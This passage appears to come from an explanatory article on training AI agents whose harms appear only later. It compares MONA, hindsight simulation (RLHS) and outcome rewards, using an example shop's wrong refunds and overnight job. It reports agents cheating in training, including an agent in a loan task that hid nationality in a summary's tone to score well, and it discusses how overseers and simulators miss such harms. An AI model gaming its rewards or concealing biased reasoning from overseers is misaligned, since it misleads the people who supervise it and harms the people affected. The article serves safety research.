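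Training this way also limits performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see that it's good. As a compromise, a developer can let rewards from the next few steps count toward an action, which makes the agent more capable but leaves more room for cheating. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so that advice may need revisiting.

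People couldn't make all the approval judgements, so a trained model would have to make most of them. Training on 10,000 runs the size of the shop's would require about eight million judgements, and the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands would also have rewarded those commands in training.

Heath tried this in the camera environment. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The experiments were also very small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run.

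Heath's study also doesn't independently replicate the main result. He reran the simpler version that uses a table of values, but took the 91.5% and 0% from the original data. His study didn't cover the language-model experiments, which matter most for agents like the shop's.

### Should approval depend on what happens?

Farquhar and colleagues warn against using simulations of what each step leads to to improve the overseer's approval, a change that would bring MONA close to RLHS. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and scored the summary by the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so led the fixed model to decisions that scored well.

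They argue that approval becomes less safe the more it depends on results. In the safest version, an overseer approves only steps that they predict would help them finish the job themselves. This is restrictive, so they generally prefer an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues. Approval based on a simulation of the agent's whole run loses most of the protection, and approval based on the real result is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. They cite the loan experiment as a specific case where hindsight feedback like that in RLHS fails.

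The objection is fair, but the loan task is an unfavourable case for hindsight because its outcome score rewarded discrimination. A more accurate simulation would only have taught the agent to discriminate better. In the television task, the outcome was exactly what the customer wanted to know. Whether to use hindsight therefore depends on whether the overseer is better at recognising bad results or bad steps. Refunds are easier to judge by their results, since a program can compare each payment with what the customer is owed. In lending, the results may look good even though the agent chose borrowers for an unacceptable reason.

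In the shop, the ways of scoring the agent would have different effects on the two delayed problems.

| Source of the score | 100 wrong refunds | The 02:00 job |
|---|---|---|
| The log at 9:39 | High score, since every call succeeded | High score, since the scheduler accepted it |
| The real result next morning | Low score for the run, with little sign of which actions caused it | The same |
| A simulated outcome, as in RLHS | Low score if the simulator has the correct discount rule | Low score if the simulation runs as far as 02:00 |
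| The overseer's approval, as in MONA | Low score if the overseer notices the misreading | Low score if the overseer works out what the job will do |

Both methods fail when the harm depends on information that neither the simulator nor the overseer has. An overseer at PocketOS who didn't know what the token could do might have approved its use, and a simulator given the same information might have predicted no damage. The climate system's temperatures from the wrong continent would be hard to catch with either method, because they looked plausible. If an error were missed, training would reinforce it, and every later run could repeat it.

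### Extending the feedback to longer tasks

The 2026 work on long tasks has mostly improved how training uses the results available during a run. A longer simulation could provide later results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one of the forecasters tested earlier, which predicts what an agent will see after each action in settings such as a command line or a web search. Developers can train agents inside its simulations, but predicting a command's output is a different task from predicting what a scheduled job will do overnight.

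Real delayed evidence can also help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces a prediction of one immediate positive reaction with predictions of several user behaviours over different periods. Separating the behaviours lets a developer see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. A shop might predict replies within an hour, disputed payments within a week and repeat orders within a month, then check the predictions as the real figures arrived. The prediction model would still need past cases to learn from, which a new kind of agent wouldn't have.

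Someone also has to decide how far ahead to look for outcomes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should state whose welfare they are training for and over what period, because something useful today can do harm through repeated use. For the shop, a period ending at 18:00 would include the refunds but miss the scheduled job. A period ending the next morning would include both but miss customers who stopped buying a month later.
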